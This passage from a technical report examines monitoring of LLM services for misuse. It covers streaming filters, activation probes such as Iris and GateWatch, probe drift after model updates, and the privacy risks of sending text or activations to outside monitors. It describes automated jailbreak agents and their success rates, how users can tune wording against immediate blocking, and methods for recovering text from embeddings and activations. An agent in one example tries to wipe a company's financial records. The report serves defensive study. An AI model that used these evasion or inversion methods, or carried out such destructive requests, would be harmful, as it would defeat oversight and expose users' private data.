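NVIDIA sets the clearest limit on how much unchecked text the user receives, because it finishes checking each chunk before sending the next. But Dana's whole email would fit in the first chunk. With the smaller 50-token chunks that NVIDIA suggests for low latency, less than a third of the email would be exposed if the check recognised the fraud from the first chunk.

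Other providers leave more of the decision to the developer. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* says that the Model Armor filter can either collect all the chunks and check them together or return a result for each chunk as it arrives. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* describes a gateway that can either block and redact violations or only record them.

Recording without blocking also lets a provider test a monitor before using it to interrupt users. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends a "detect mode" for this purpose. The provider can count false alarms on real traffic and adjust the settings without customers noticing. Even a provider that intends to hold every answer might therefore start by monitoring copies.

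When a filter stops a stream partway, the client's software has to deal with the fragment. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that its classifiers end such a stream with the stop reason "refusal". The response still has the normal success code, so a developer who only counts errors will miss the refusal. The developer must also remove or reword the offending request, or Anthropic will keep refusing to continue the conversation.

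### What the provider can do after an alert

The provider can stop an answer that is still streaming. Once it is complete, the provider can only act on the user's account or prepare for the next request. Microsoft monitors its Azure service for patterns of abuse in addition to filtering individual answers.

OpenAI responds in stages. When a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the customer loses access to the model. The customer is often a company with many users of its own. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if the company attaches an identifier to each user, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole company may lose access. For customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, OpenAI also returns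 errors on individual suspicious requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer, possibly because it has less data to review later.

Waiting for several flags before acting protects innocent users from the monitor's occasional mistakes. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, as in the earlier example, and the provider acts on an account after five flags. A harmless user with 100 exchanges has about a 0.3% chance of reaching five flags, while someone with ten harmful exchanges is almost certain to reach them. If the monitor blocked every flagged answer instead, the harmless user would lose about one of those 100 answers.

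This calculation is too optimistic because it treats false alarms as random. A security researcher who asks about break-ins every day may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate security work, and it lets customers appeal. Human review before a suspension is therefore worth the effort, and monitoring a copy leaves time for it.

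Waiting to act on flagged requests may also make the monitor harder to evade. When a request is blocked immediately, the user knows that wording failed and can try another. If the answer arrives as usual and the provider closes the account two days later, the user can't easily tell which request caused the closure. The drawback is that the user receives every answer until then.

### Which harms can't wait

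An alert that comes after delivery is of little use when one answer is enough to cause the harm, such as complete instructions for making a dangerous substance or a tool call that sends money. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI tells developers to review each proposed tool call before it runs and to block the call if the review is unavailable.

A late alert does less harm when the misuse depends on continued help. A fraud campaign may need new messages every day, and someone breaking into a company's network may need advice on each new obstacle, so an alert after the third exchange can prevent the fourth. The number of further answers the user gets is roughly the rate of requests multiplied by the time the provider takes to act. If the provider takes ten minutes, a person who sends a message every two minutes gets five more answers, while an agent that sends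 a request every five seconds gets 120. The time allowed for review should therefore depend on how fast the client sends requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sorts alerts into early, in-window and late ones instead of counting them all equally.

Providers that offer asynchronous checks recommend them only for some uses. Microsoft suggests its Asynchronous Filter for internal programming tools and creative writing assistants, and its default filter for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. This advice suits accidental exposure better than misuse, because the asynchronous filter relies on the client to hide flagged text.

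OpenAI varies the timing by subject as well as by user. According to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, some of these requests in ChatGPT, the Codex coding tool and the developer interface go through an extra automated check before the user receives the answer. OpenAI stresses that a notice of this check does not mean the user has broken a rule. A quick first check must pick the right requests, because any harmful request it misses is answered without the extra check.

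## The case for sending internal features instead of text

The main argument for sending internal features is that the monitor can reuse work the first model has already done. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the exchange from the start, which often takes too much compute for a quick first check that has to run on every request. When the first model writes "password" in the email to Dana Okafor, its activations for that token also reflect the earlier text, including the user's request to get a colleague's password, so a probe can score the token without rereading the conversation.

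A probe that reads internal features can need far less computation than a monitor that reads text. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with text monitors including Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token it reads, which takes roughly 208 billion arithmetic operations. The probe needs about 690,000, some 300,000 times fewer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. If that ratio held for a model with 500 billion parameters, simple probes would match a 10-billion-parameter monitor with almost no added computation.

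OpenAI uses probes on its internal traffic to look for misbehaving models rather than misuse by customers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of a cascade, below a model-based reviewer. According to SecurityWeek, the probes inspect the model's activity at every token it produces.

### From activations to a score

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

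*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *h* stands for the numbers in the activation, *w* for the weights, *b* for the constant and *p* for the score. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only three, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, 0.25 and 1.0 and a constant of −0.5. The sum *s* would be 2.75 and the score 0.94, the same as the phishing score for Dana's email in the earlier example. To find the weights, engineers run labelled examples through the model and adjust the probe, leaving the model unchanged, until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low.

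A linear probe scores each token separately, so one odd word can cause a false alarm. Averaging the score *s* over the last few tokens makes this less likely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that uses linear probes trained with this kind of smoothing and combines their scores with those of separate classifiers.

A recurrent probe has a memory, a short list of numbers that it updates at every token. Alfano and colleagues use a design called minGRU, which updates each number in the memory as follows:

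*m*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ) × *m*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ × *c*ₜ

The new value *m*ₜ mixes the old value *m*ₜ₋₁ with *c*ₜ, which the probe computes from the current token. The gate *g*ₜ, a number between 0 and 1 also computed from the current token, sets how much of the old value to replace. When the gate stays near 0, the memory barely changes, so a suspicious request can still raise the score of a tool call thousands of tokens later. The probe then applies the linear formula to the memory instead of the activation. Since the memory has a fixed size, scoring a token takes the same amount of computation at the end of a long conversation as at the beginning.

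Neither kind of probe explains its score, because the individual numbers in an activation rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to solve this problem. It converts an activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and can reconstruct the original activation from that list. Many of the features match recognisable concepts, such as a promotional offer, and a probe can use them as inputs.

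Researchers disagree about whether these features improve accuracy. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI's interpretability team, found that the features beat raw activations when computing power is limited. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) cites other studies that found no consistent advantage.

### How much data leaves the engine

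Activations take up far more space than the text they come from. Each number in 16-bit form occupies 2 bytes, so an activation of 5,120 numbers, the size that the probe of Alfano and colleagues reads, occupies 10,240 bytes for each token at each layer. A token of English text is about 4 bytes. The table shows what a relay would have to carry for a busy service that processes 100,000 tokens per second:

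| What the relay sends | Bytes per token | Megabytes per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation from one layer | 10,240 | 1,024 | 88 terabytes |
| 64 features computed from the activation | 128 | 12.8 | 1.1 terabytes |
| The text | about 4 | 0.4 | 35 gigabytes |
| One probe score | 2 | 0.2 | 17 gigabytes |

Sending the full activations from a single layer would use about 80% of a 10-gigabit-per-second network link, so there would be no room for a second layer. Sending the text would use about 0.03%.

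The interpretability company Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens took about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token.

Moving so much data can also slow the model down, because the GPU sits idle if each pass waits for a copy to reach the computer's main memory. Goodfire avoided this by copying the activations to a reserved area of the GPU's own memory, which is quick. A separate thread then moved them to main memory, and another sorted them by request and wrote them to disk. Each group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten groups could finish the job in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. Its system only read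 existing text, but a live service also has to collect activations while the model writes.

For these reasons, an operator would normally compress the activations before they leave the engine. A learned projection can turn 5,120 numbers into 64, each a weighted sum of the originals passed through a simple function. This makes the data 80 times smaller, but the projection keeps only what helped with the task it was trained on, so features chosen to reveal cyberattacks may be useless to a monitor that looks for fraud.

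The projection also accounts for about 95% of the arithmetic in Alfano and colleagues' probe. A relay that forwards the 64 features has therefore already done most of the probe's computation, and the engine could do the rest with little extra compute and send only a score. Sending the features instead mainly benefits whoever runs the outside monitor, who can retrain the last step, compare several requests from one account, or hide the final rule from an intruder on the serving machine.

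Even the 64 features take up 32 times as much space as the text, so the argument for sending features depends on saving computation, not bandwidth. Full activations also don't reliably hide what the user wrote. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated activations into written descriptions that could include a user's gender or occupation.

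### Training the Iris Cyber Probe

The Iris Cyber Probe, by Alfano and colleagues, shows what a small classifier can achieve with a large training set. It looks for requests for help with cyberattacks and for moments when the model gives that help. Reflection AI published the probe in November 2026 for Beam, its own 501-billion-parameter model. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported Beam's announcement a month earlier.

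Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on 52,387 conversations, most of them between users and agents that can run tools. Slightly more than half came from real deployments and another 14% from outside vendors. The rest came from an automated attacker, an LLM agent that receives a goal, such as stealing credentials, and tries to get a model to carry it out. It can follow up on partial progress, alter the results of tool calls, or return to an earlier point and try something else. Within 256 queries per goal, it got Beam to comply with 84 of 100 harmful goals, compared with 54 for PAIR, an older automated method.

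A harmful conversation also contains harmless parts, such as greetings, refusals and unrelated work, so an LLM divided each conversation into chunks that each contain one request, action or explanation. A judge, also an LLM, then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. When an answer was uncertain, the judge answered more specific questions or followed both possible answers. A chunk received a label only if every path led to the same result. This produced about 1.04 million labelled chunks, of which 22% were harmful. The procedure is too slow for live traffic, but the probe can be trained on its labels in advance.

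Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with either one label per chunk or one per conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, and the probe trained on conversation labels scored 0.64. The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better, though, at recognising that a conversation contained harm somewhere.

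The finished probe reads the activations that enter layer 26 of Beam, counting from zero. It reduces these 5,120 numbers to 64 features, updates a recurrent memory of 128 numbers and computes a score. It has about 350,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as Beam.

During training, each token's error counts in proportion to

e^(*s* ÷ 0.1)

where *s* is the token's raw score from the linear formula. If two tokens in a chunk have raw scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the first counts about 148 times as much as the second. In a harmful chunk, training thus mainly raises the score of the most suspicious token, so the harmless words around it don't have to score high too. In a harmless chunk, it mainly lowers the score of the token most likely to cause a false alarm.

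### What Iris catches and misses

Alfano and colleagues gave the probe and three text monitors the same task on 6,282 new conversations. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a separate validation set. They also tested the monitors on isolated requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark, without changing the thresholds. Kimi K3 caught the most harmful chunks of the three text monitors:

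| What the monitor flagged | Iris probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations with any harmful chunk | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Entirely harmless conversations | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe's main advantage is locating harm within a conversation, which would make it much more useful to a relay that has to stop the harmful part and deliver the rest. A provider that only wants to know which accounts to review would get similar results from either monitor at this setting. In one example, a user asked the agent to destroy a company's financial records by overwriting the database with random data, and described this as a routine step in closing an account. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, while Kimi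 K3 flagged neither.

The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, mostly in conversations that contained harm elsewhere. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those conversations but only 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless ones. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the apparent false alarms, many appeared to contain harm that the judge had missed.

The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the same judge labelled both the training and test data. The probe therefore had about a million examples of how this judge applies the policy, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions and made a single call per chunk. A text monitor trained on the same labels might close part of the gap, though it would still cost far more to run.

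On isolated requests, the probe flagged slightly more harmful cases than Kimi K3 but about twice as many harmless ones. When Alfano and colleagues compared the monitors across false-positive rates below 10%, all three text monitors did better than the probe. The probe was trained on long agent sessions, which may explain this. A service that mostly answers single questions should therefore not expect the 93.1% figure to apply.

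*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probe designs have difficulty moving from short inputs to long ones. Iris, a probe trained on conversations of up to 221,000 tokens, flagged only 0.56% of a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of them much longer than the training conversations. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, but it judged each session as a whole, while the probe could raise a false alarm at every token.

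A relay that blocks output also needs the alert to come early. The first alert came before or during the first harmful chunk in 66% of the harmful conversations and after it in 28%. The other 6% produced no alert. Stopping each conversation at the first alert would therefore have let the first harmful chunk through in about a third of them.

The probe did better against recorded jailbreaks. An attack agent from the security company Gray Swan had made 15,507 attempts on Beam, of which 1,282 succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts, the probe flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 while the model was writing. It missed 87, which would cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attack agent had no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt. Even so, for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack went unflagged.

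Training such a probe also requires users' conversations. A probe trained only on the automated attacker's conversations scored 0.70 at locating harm in the deployment and vendor data, on the same scale from chance to perfect. One trained on a similar number of chunks from all the sources scored 0.84. So even a relay that forwards only numbers may depend on real conversations that someone collected and labelled.

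### Releasing each token after its score

Alfano and colleagues tested Iris inline, so the client's software released each token only after its score arrived. They ran Beam on four GPUs with SGLang. The probe either shared one of the four or had a fifth to itself. With 64 simultaneous users, the results were:

| | No probe | Probe shares a GPU | Probe has its own GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in use | 4 | 4 | 5 |
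| Output, relative to no probe | 100% | 95.2% | 99.4% |
| Output per GPU, relative to no probe | 100% | 95.2% | 79.5% |
| Median time to the complete answer | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

Running the probe on a separate GPU reduces total output by only 0.6%, but output per GPU falls by about a fifth because of the extra hardware. A service that is short of GPUs would do better to let the probe share one with the language model. Sharing raised the median time to first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds, which few people would notice in a chat. It also added about half a second to each complete answer, which matters more for agents.

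The probe does very little arithmetic, so most of the delay probably comes from scheduling the scores and holding tokens until the scores arrive. A faster classifier wouldn't necessarily remove that delay.

### GateWatch and yes-or-no features

GateWatch (Spanioli and David, November 2026) reduces a monitor to a short logical rule based on sparse autoencoder features. For each feature, it records only whether the feature was active on the last token, on any token so far, or on at least two tokens. In an example from the paper, a spam rule requires a feature for promotional offers to have been active on at least one token and a feature for personal forms of address to be inactive on the last token. "Get your free prize" meets both conditions, while "Thanks, John" does not.

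To build a rule, GateWatch ranks the yes-or-no features by

| share of positive examples where the feature is active − share of negative examples where it is active |

where the bars mean that the sign doesn't matter. If a feature is active in 70% of spam messages and 10% of others, its value is 0.6. GateWatch keeps the features with the highest values and tries three ways to combine them. It can search directly for a short formula, train a network of logic gates, or fit an ordinary classifier and shrink it with software that engineers use to design computer chips. It then keeps the rule that does best on examples set aside for this purpose.

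Spanioli and David tested the method on 24 classification tasks with Google's Gemma-2-9B. Rules built by direct search averaged 80.49% accuracy with 3.8 features each. A conventional probe with access to 16,384 sparse features reached 81.66%, and the best probes on raw activations reached 83.84%. Each rule needs about 26 kilobytes of memory, while the conventional sparse probe and its full autoencoder need roughly 115,000 kilobytes. With 1,000 rules running at once inside vLLM, the model kept 97–98% of its normal speed.

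Rules that combine a few yes-or-no features could suit a separate monitor well. Four such features fit into half a byte per token, less than the text itself. An outside reviewer could read the whole rule and check which condition triggered an alert, but would still have to trust the features' names, which another program generates and sometimes gets wrong.

GateWatch nearly tied with the conventional probe only when it had more access. It could draw on all 42 layers and every token, while the conventional probe used the last token at one layer. With the same access, GateWatch's short rules trailed by 7.64 percentage points. The type of task also mattered. The rules were 5.58 points behind the conventional probe on 11 tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other, but 2.57 points ahead on 13 tasks that depend mainly on which concepts appear. This could be a serious weakness in detecting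 misuse, because a phishing email and a warning about phishing contain many of the same concepts. Spanioli and David used benchmark tasks such as spam and clickbait, not live attempts at misuse. A misuse monitor that was wrong on one exchange in five would produce far too many false alarms.

### When the model changes

Critics object that each probe fits only one version of one model. A text monitor can read any model's output, but a probe's weights refer to particular positions in the activations, and further training can change what those positions mean. The probe may then produce wrong scores without any error message.

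Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often probes lose accuracy after a model is updated. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. The models then went through up to twelve kinds of update while the probes stayed the same. Repeating this for six layers and five training runs gave 2,520 comparisons. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

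The results depended mostly on the type of update. Quantization, which stores the model's parameters with fewer bits, caused a big drop in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model on new examples, caused a big drop in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. In about one in seven fine-tuning cases, the AUC fell below 0.70, the level below which Duan considered a probe unusable.

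The frequency of big drops also varied by task. Across all updates, 57% of probes for personal information had one, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for refusals. The median probe for harmful requests lost 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate, enough to matter to a service that relies on it to block misuse.

In most cases, the information was still present in the updated model but had moved. Duan could therefore repair the probes without new labels:

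1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model and save both sets of activations.
2. Find a mathematical transformation that turns the new activations into close matches for the old ones.
3. Apply the transformation to live activations and give the result to the old probe.

In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 probes needed repair, and this procedure fixed all of them. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but typical results were much better. Probes for harmful requests had a median AUC of at least 0.954 after repair, compared with 0.951 before the update.

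This repair works only if the two versions share the same structure, so an entirely new model needs a new probe. The expensive labels can still be reused, because they describe the text, not the activations. Alfano and colleagues trained Iris partly on conversations other models had produced, by running the text through Beam. For a successor to Beam, Reflection AI could run the same 2.1 billion tokens through the new model and train the small probe again. Collecting the activations would take a little over four hours at the speed Goodfire achieved with ten groups of eight GPUs.

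An outside organisation that runs the probe depends on the provider to announce every update and to supply activations from both versions of the model for the repair. If the provider fine-tunes the model without telling the organisation, the relay will still deliver features in the same format, but the outside monitor may miss misuse that it used to catch.

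## The case for keeping content inside the serving environment

If the monitor runs outside the serving environment, text, features and metadata all have to be sent to it. The alternative is to run the monitor beside the serving engine, let it read everything there, and send only its verdict outside. Supporters accept that a provider has to look for misuse, but they object to extra copies because an intruder can steal any copy, a court can demand it, and its holder can reuse it for something the user never agreed to.

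Suppose a woman with HIV has just been prescribed the heart drug digoxin, and she asks a model what dose would be dangerous alongside her HIV tablets. The model explains the risk and tells her to call her pharmacist. Because an overdose of digoxin can kill, a monitor built to detect poisoning plots may flag this exchange by mistake.

Such mistakes would account for most of what outside reviewers receive. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, a relay that forwarded only the 10,178 flagged ones would send out 9,998 harmless exchanges like Ruth's to catch 180 harmful ones. Forwarding everything would raise the number of harmless exchanges sent out to 999,800.

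The risk also grows with the number of organisations that hold a copy. If each of *k* holders has a probability *p* of a breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With an illustrative *p* of 2%, one holder gives a 2% risk and five holders give 9.6%.

Stored conversations are also subject to court orders. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because the company had never kept their data.

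### What each recipient would learn about Ruth

| What the relay sends | In Ruth's case | What the recipient can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | The whole answer, which mentions her name, her HIV and both drugs | Who she is and which illness she has |
| Redacted excerpt | The sentence about a dangerous dose, without her name or illness | That someone asked about an overdose |
| Full activations | Thousands of numbers for each token | Possibly every word, if the recipient has the model |
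| Compressed features | 64 numbers for each token, or a list of active concepts | Probably the subject, perhaps more |
| Metadata | A scrambled account ID, 23:40, 412 tokens, no tool calls | When she uses the service, and sometimes the subject |
| Verdict | "Poisoning, low severity" | That the monitor suspected this account |

Even the verdict alone can hurt Ruth, because it attaches a false accusation to her account. Someone who receives only the verdict cannot learn that she was asking about her own pills.

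Redaction is meant to remove personal details from text while keeping the useful part. OpenAI has released a downloadable model for this, called Privacy Filter. *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* lists names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and login credentials among the details that such text may contain. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* adds that the filter uses context to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. An operator can run the filter beside the serving engine, which avoids sending the unredacted text to another company.

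A filter that removed Ruth's name could still leave "a 41-year-old teacher with HIV who started digoxin this week", and a colleague might recognise her. Removing her age, job and illness would protect her better, but her question looks innocent because of the illness. The same conflict arises with real misuse. In the phishing email to Dana Okafor, the target's name and the false link are both personal details and evidence of fraud.

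### Recovering text from an embedding

People often assume that features are anonymous because nobody can read them. Researchers have tested this assumption most often on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole passage. Software uses embeddings to find passages with similar meanings, so a relay might send them to help an outside monitor look for related requests.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) attacked three embedding models with an existing method called vec2text. One network makes a first guess at the text from its embedding. The attacker then embeds the guess, and a second network compares the result with the stolen embedding and revises the wording. The attack repeats this revision up to five times.

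With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of 800 health-related instructions exactly, apart from capitals and spacing, compared with 24.5% of general instructions. Each text had 60 to 80 characters, about the length of "Is digoxin dangerous if I already take tablets for HIV every day?" Health questions often follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which may explain their higher rate. A long medical history would probably be much harder to recover word for word.

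The attacker needed only to submit text to the embedding model and see the results, without access to its weights, as any paying customer can. Training the two networks took about 62 hours on five GPUs.

Concealing which embedding model the relay uses may not help much. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes *vec2vec*, a method that converts embeddings from one model into those of another without any examples of the same text in both. For the best pairs of models, every converted embedding was closer to its correct match than to any other embedding. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses a linear transformation for the same purpose and notes that such conversions can extend attacks to unknown proprietary models.

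### Recovering text from activations

Activations reveal more than embeddings because they include a separate list of numbers for each token. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never give the same activations at the last token. They treat the gap between the two prompts' activations as a smooth function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with zero volume. For any two different prompts, they construct parameters that make the gap nonzero, which rules out the first case. Random starting parameters therefore have zero probability of falling in that set, and ordinary training does not move them into it.

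They also looked for exceptions. About 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts produced no two with identical activations.

Their algorithm, SipIt, uses this result to recover the prompt. The activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker can work from left to right:

1. Run the model on a candidate for the first token and compare the result with the stolen activation.
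2. Try other candidates until one matches.
3. Keep that token and repeat the search at the next position.

For a prompt of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, this takes at most *T* × *V* trials. If Ruth's question has 15 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, the limit is 750,000 trials, whereas testing every possible 15-token prompt would take 50,000^15. SipIt tries the most promising candidates first, so it usually needs far fewer trials than the limit.

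SipIt recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered every 10-token prompt from a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, in an average of about nine minutes each. At that rate, a 400-token conversation would take roughly six hours.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2. The most thorough version recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly. Most of the errors were in common function words, and the search recovered content words almost perfectly. An attacker might therefore get "for" wrong in Ruth's question and still read "digoxin" and "HIV". The attacker can also check a reconstruction without seeing the original, by running the model on it and comparing the resulting activations with the stolen ones.

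Both attacks require the model's weights and the activations of every token at one layer. Beam's weights are public, so a relay that sends every token's activations to an outside monitor is in effect sending the text. With a closed model, an outsider would first have to obtain the weights. In theory, the last token's activation is enough to identify the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to do this to future work. Sending one activation per answer is therefore safer in practice than sending one per token.

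The proof covers complete activations, but compression can give different texts the same numbers. A compressed feature may still reveal a lot about the text. A 2-byte probe score has up to 65,536 possible values, so someone with the model and the probe could use per-token scores to rule out many candidates at each position. A single score for the whole answer would reveal far less.

Yes-or-no features also carry information. In a test on images, *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) kept only the strongest 5% of activations. An attacker who knew which ones were active, but not their values, reconstructed the images almost as well as one who had both, with similarity scores of 0.428 and 0.435, where 1 means identical. The result may not hold for text, and a rule that uses four features exposes much less than a full list of active features.

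### Can noise hide the text?

A common defence is to add random noise to the internal features before they leave the serving environment. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 settings of such noise, and none gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness. Under one noise pattern, a simple attacker picked the right text from 500 candidates only 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% under other noise that disturbed the model equally. But an attacker who knew the pattern and allowed for it succeeded every time.

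*Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (2026) describes a learned transformation that hid prompts from an attacker who looked up the nearest known token. A second attacker, who had another transformation trained the same way and could run chosen inputs through it, recovered all 2,794 content tokens in 96 prompts. A vendor's claim that its features resist reconstruction therefore means little unless the vendor describes the attacks it tried.

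In *DeepInvert*, Huang, Hong and Wei (2026) attacked nine methods that disguise prompts before they reach a cloud service. In one example, the attack recovered a woman's age and antidepressant from an emergency department note, but it got her temperature wrong and changed "major" depressive disorder to "minor". It recovered 77% of the sensitive tokens across the medical dataset containing that note.

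Huang and colleagues also found that, on simple tasks that give a whole sentence one label, some noise-based defences limited recovery and still let the classifier work. Misuse detection is more like these tasks than like text generation, which Bell's measure of usefulness reflects, so a monitor might tolerate more noise than Bell's results suggest. But it would still have to tell Ruth from a poisoner, and noise could easily erase that difference.

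### Topics in encrypted traffic

Metadata can also give away the subject of a conversation. Encryption hides the words in a message but leaves its size almost unchanged:

encrypted size = original size + a constant

When a service streams an encrypted answer, an observer on the network can see roughly how long each piece is and when it was sent. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal the topic. They asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, in 100 different wordings, and mixed these questions with 11,716 unrelated ones. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces alone.

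For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5–20% of the conversations on the chosen topic without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic. An internet provider or a government could use this method to find people who ask about HIV.

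The attack has limits. The observer has to choose a topic in advance and train a classifier for it. The other questions in the test covered many subjects, so distinguishing Ruth's question from others about medicines would probably be harder. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models also leaked less than most, possibly because they group more tokens into each piece.

McDonald and Bar Or's attack involves watching the connection between the service and the user. A relay that forwards each chunk to an outside monitor creates a second connection with a similar pattern of times and lengths. If the relay includes the time and length of every token in its metadata, the recipient gets this pattern without intercepting anything. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, larger groups of tokens and extra dummy packets, and each defence weakened the attack without stopping it. A relay that doesn't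 need an immediate verdict can reveal less by sending one message after the answer ends, with the time and length rounded.

### Reporting on groups of conversations

A provider can also analyse conversations inside its own environment and show people only the overall patterns. Anthropic introduced a system of this kind, Clio, in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts facets of each conversation, such as its subject and what the user wanted done.
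2. The system turns these descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A language model gives each cluster a title and a summary that leave out private details.
4. The system removes clusters with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the rest for anything that could identify someone.

Ruth's conversation might be summarized as "asks whether two medicines are safe together" and grouped with thousands of similar ones. An analyst would see that many people ask about drug interactions, but not that Ruth was one of them.

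This method can show a provider a kind of misuse it had not thought to look for. In 2024, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. But the minimum cluster size that hides Ruth also hides a single person planning a poisoning. The provider also can't use a cluster summary to justify blocking a particular answer, and the summary arrives after the user has received the text. To act on a suspicious cluster, the provider has to trace it back to accounts and conversations, which gives up some of the privacy the summaries provided.

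### What providers keep

Keeping content inside protects users less if the provider stores it for a long time. The main terms for businesses and developers are:

| Arrangement | Content the provider keeps | Exceptions and other records |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Abuse-monitoring logs, up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | None after the request | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
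| Anthropic, default | Inputs and outputs, up to 30 days | Longer to enforce its usage policy or obey the law |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | None after the response | Safety classifier results, and content needed to obey the law or combat misuse |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Inputs and outputs, at least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations; temporary zero retention for eligible customers |

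Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data* (2026) quotes OpenAI's default. OpenAI requires customers to get approval for zero retention. They can also apply for an intermediate option that keeps their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs, except for some images and files in rare cases. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the company's default, and its *API and data retention* defines its zero-retention terms. Under those terms, Anthropic still keeps the safety classifiers' results to enforce its rules. For most conversations this is close to the verdict-only arrangement, since Anthropic keeps the verdict without the text.

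The stricter rule for Anthropic's most capable models took effect in June 2026, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* now also applies it to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one kind of jailbreak, for example, the attacker makes hundreds of small changes to a prompt until the model complies. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

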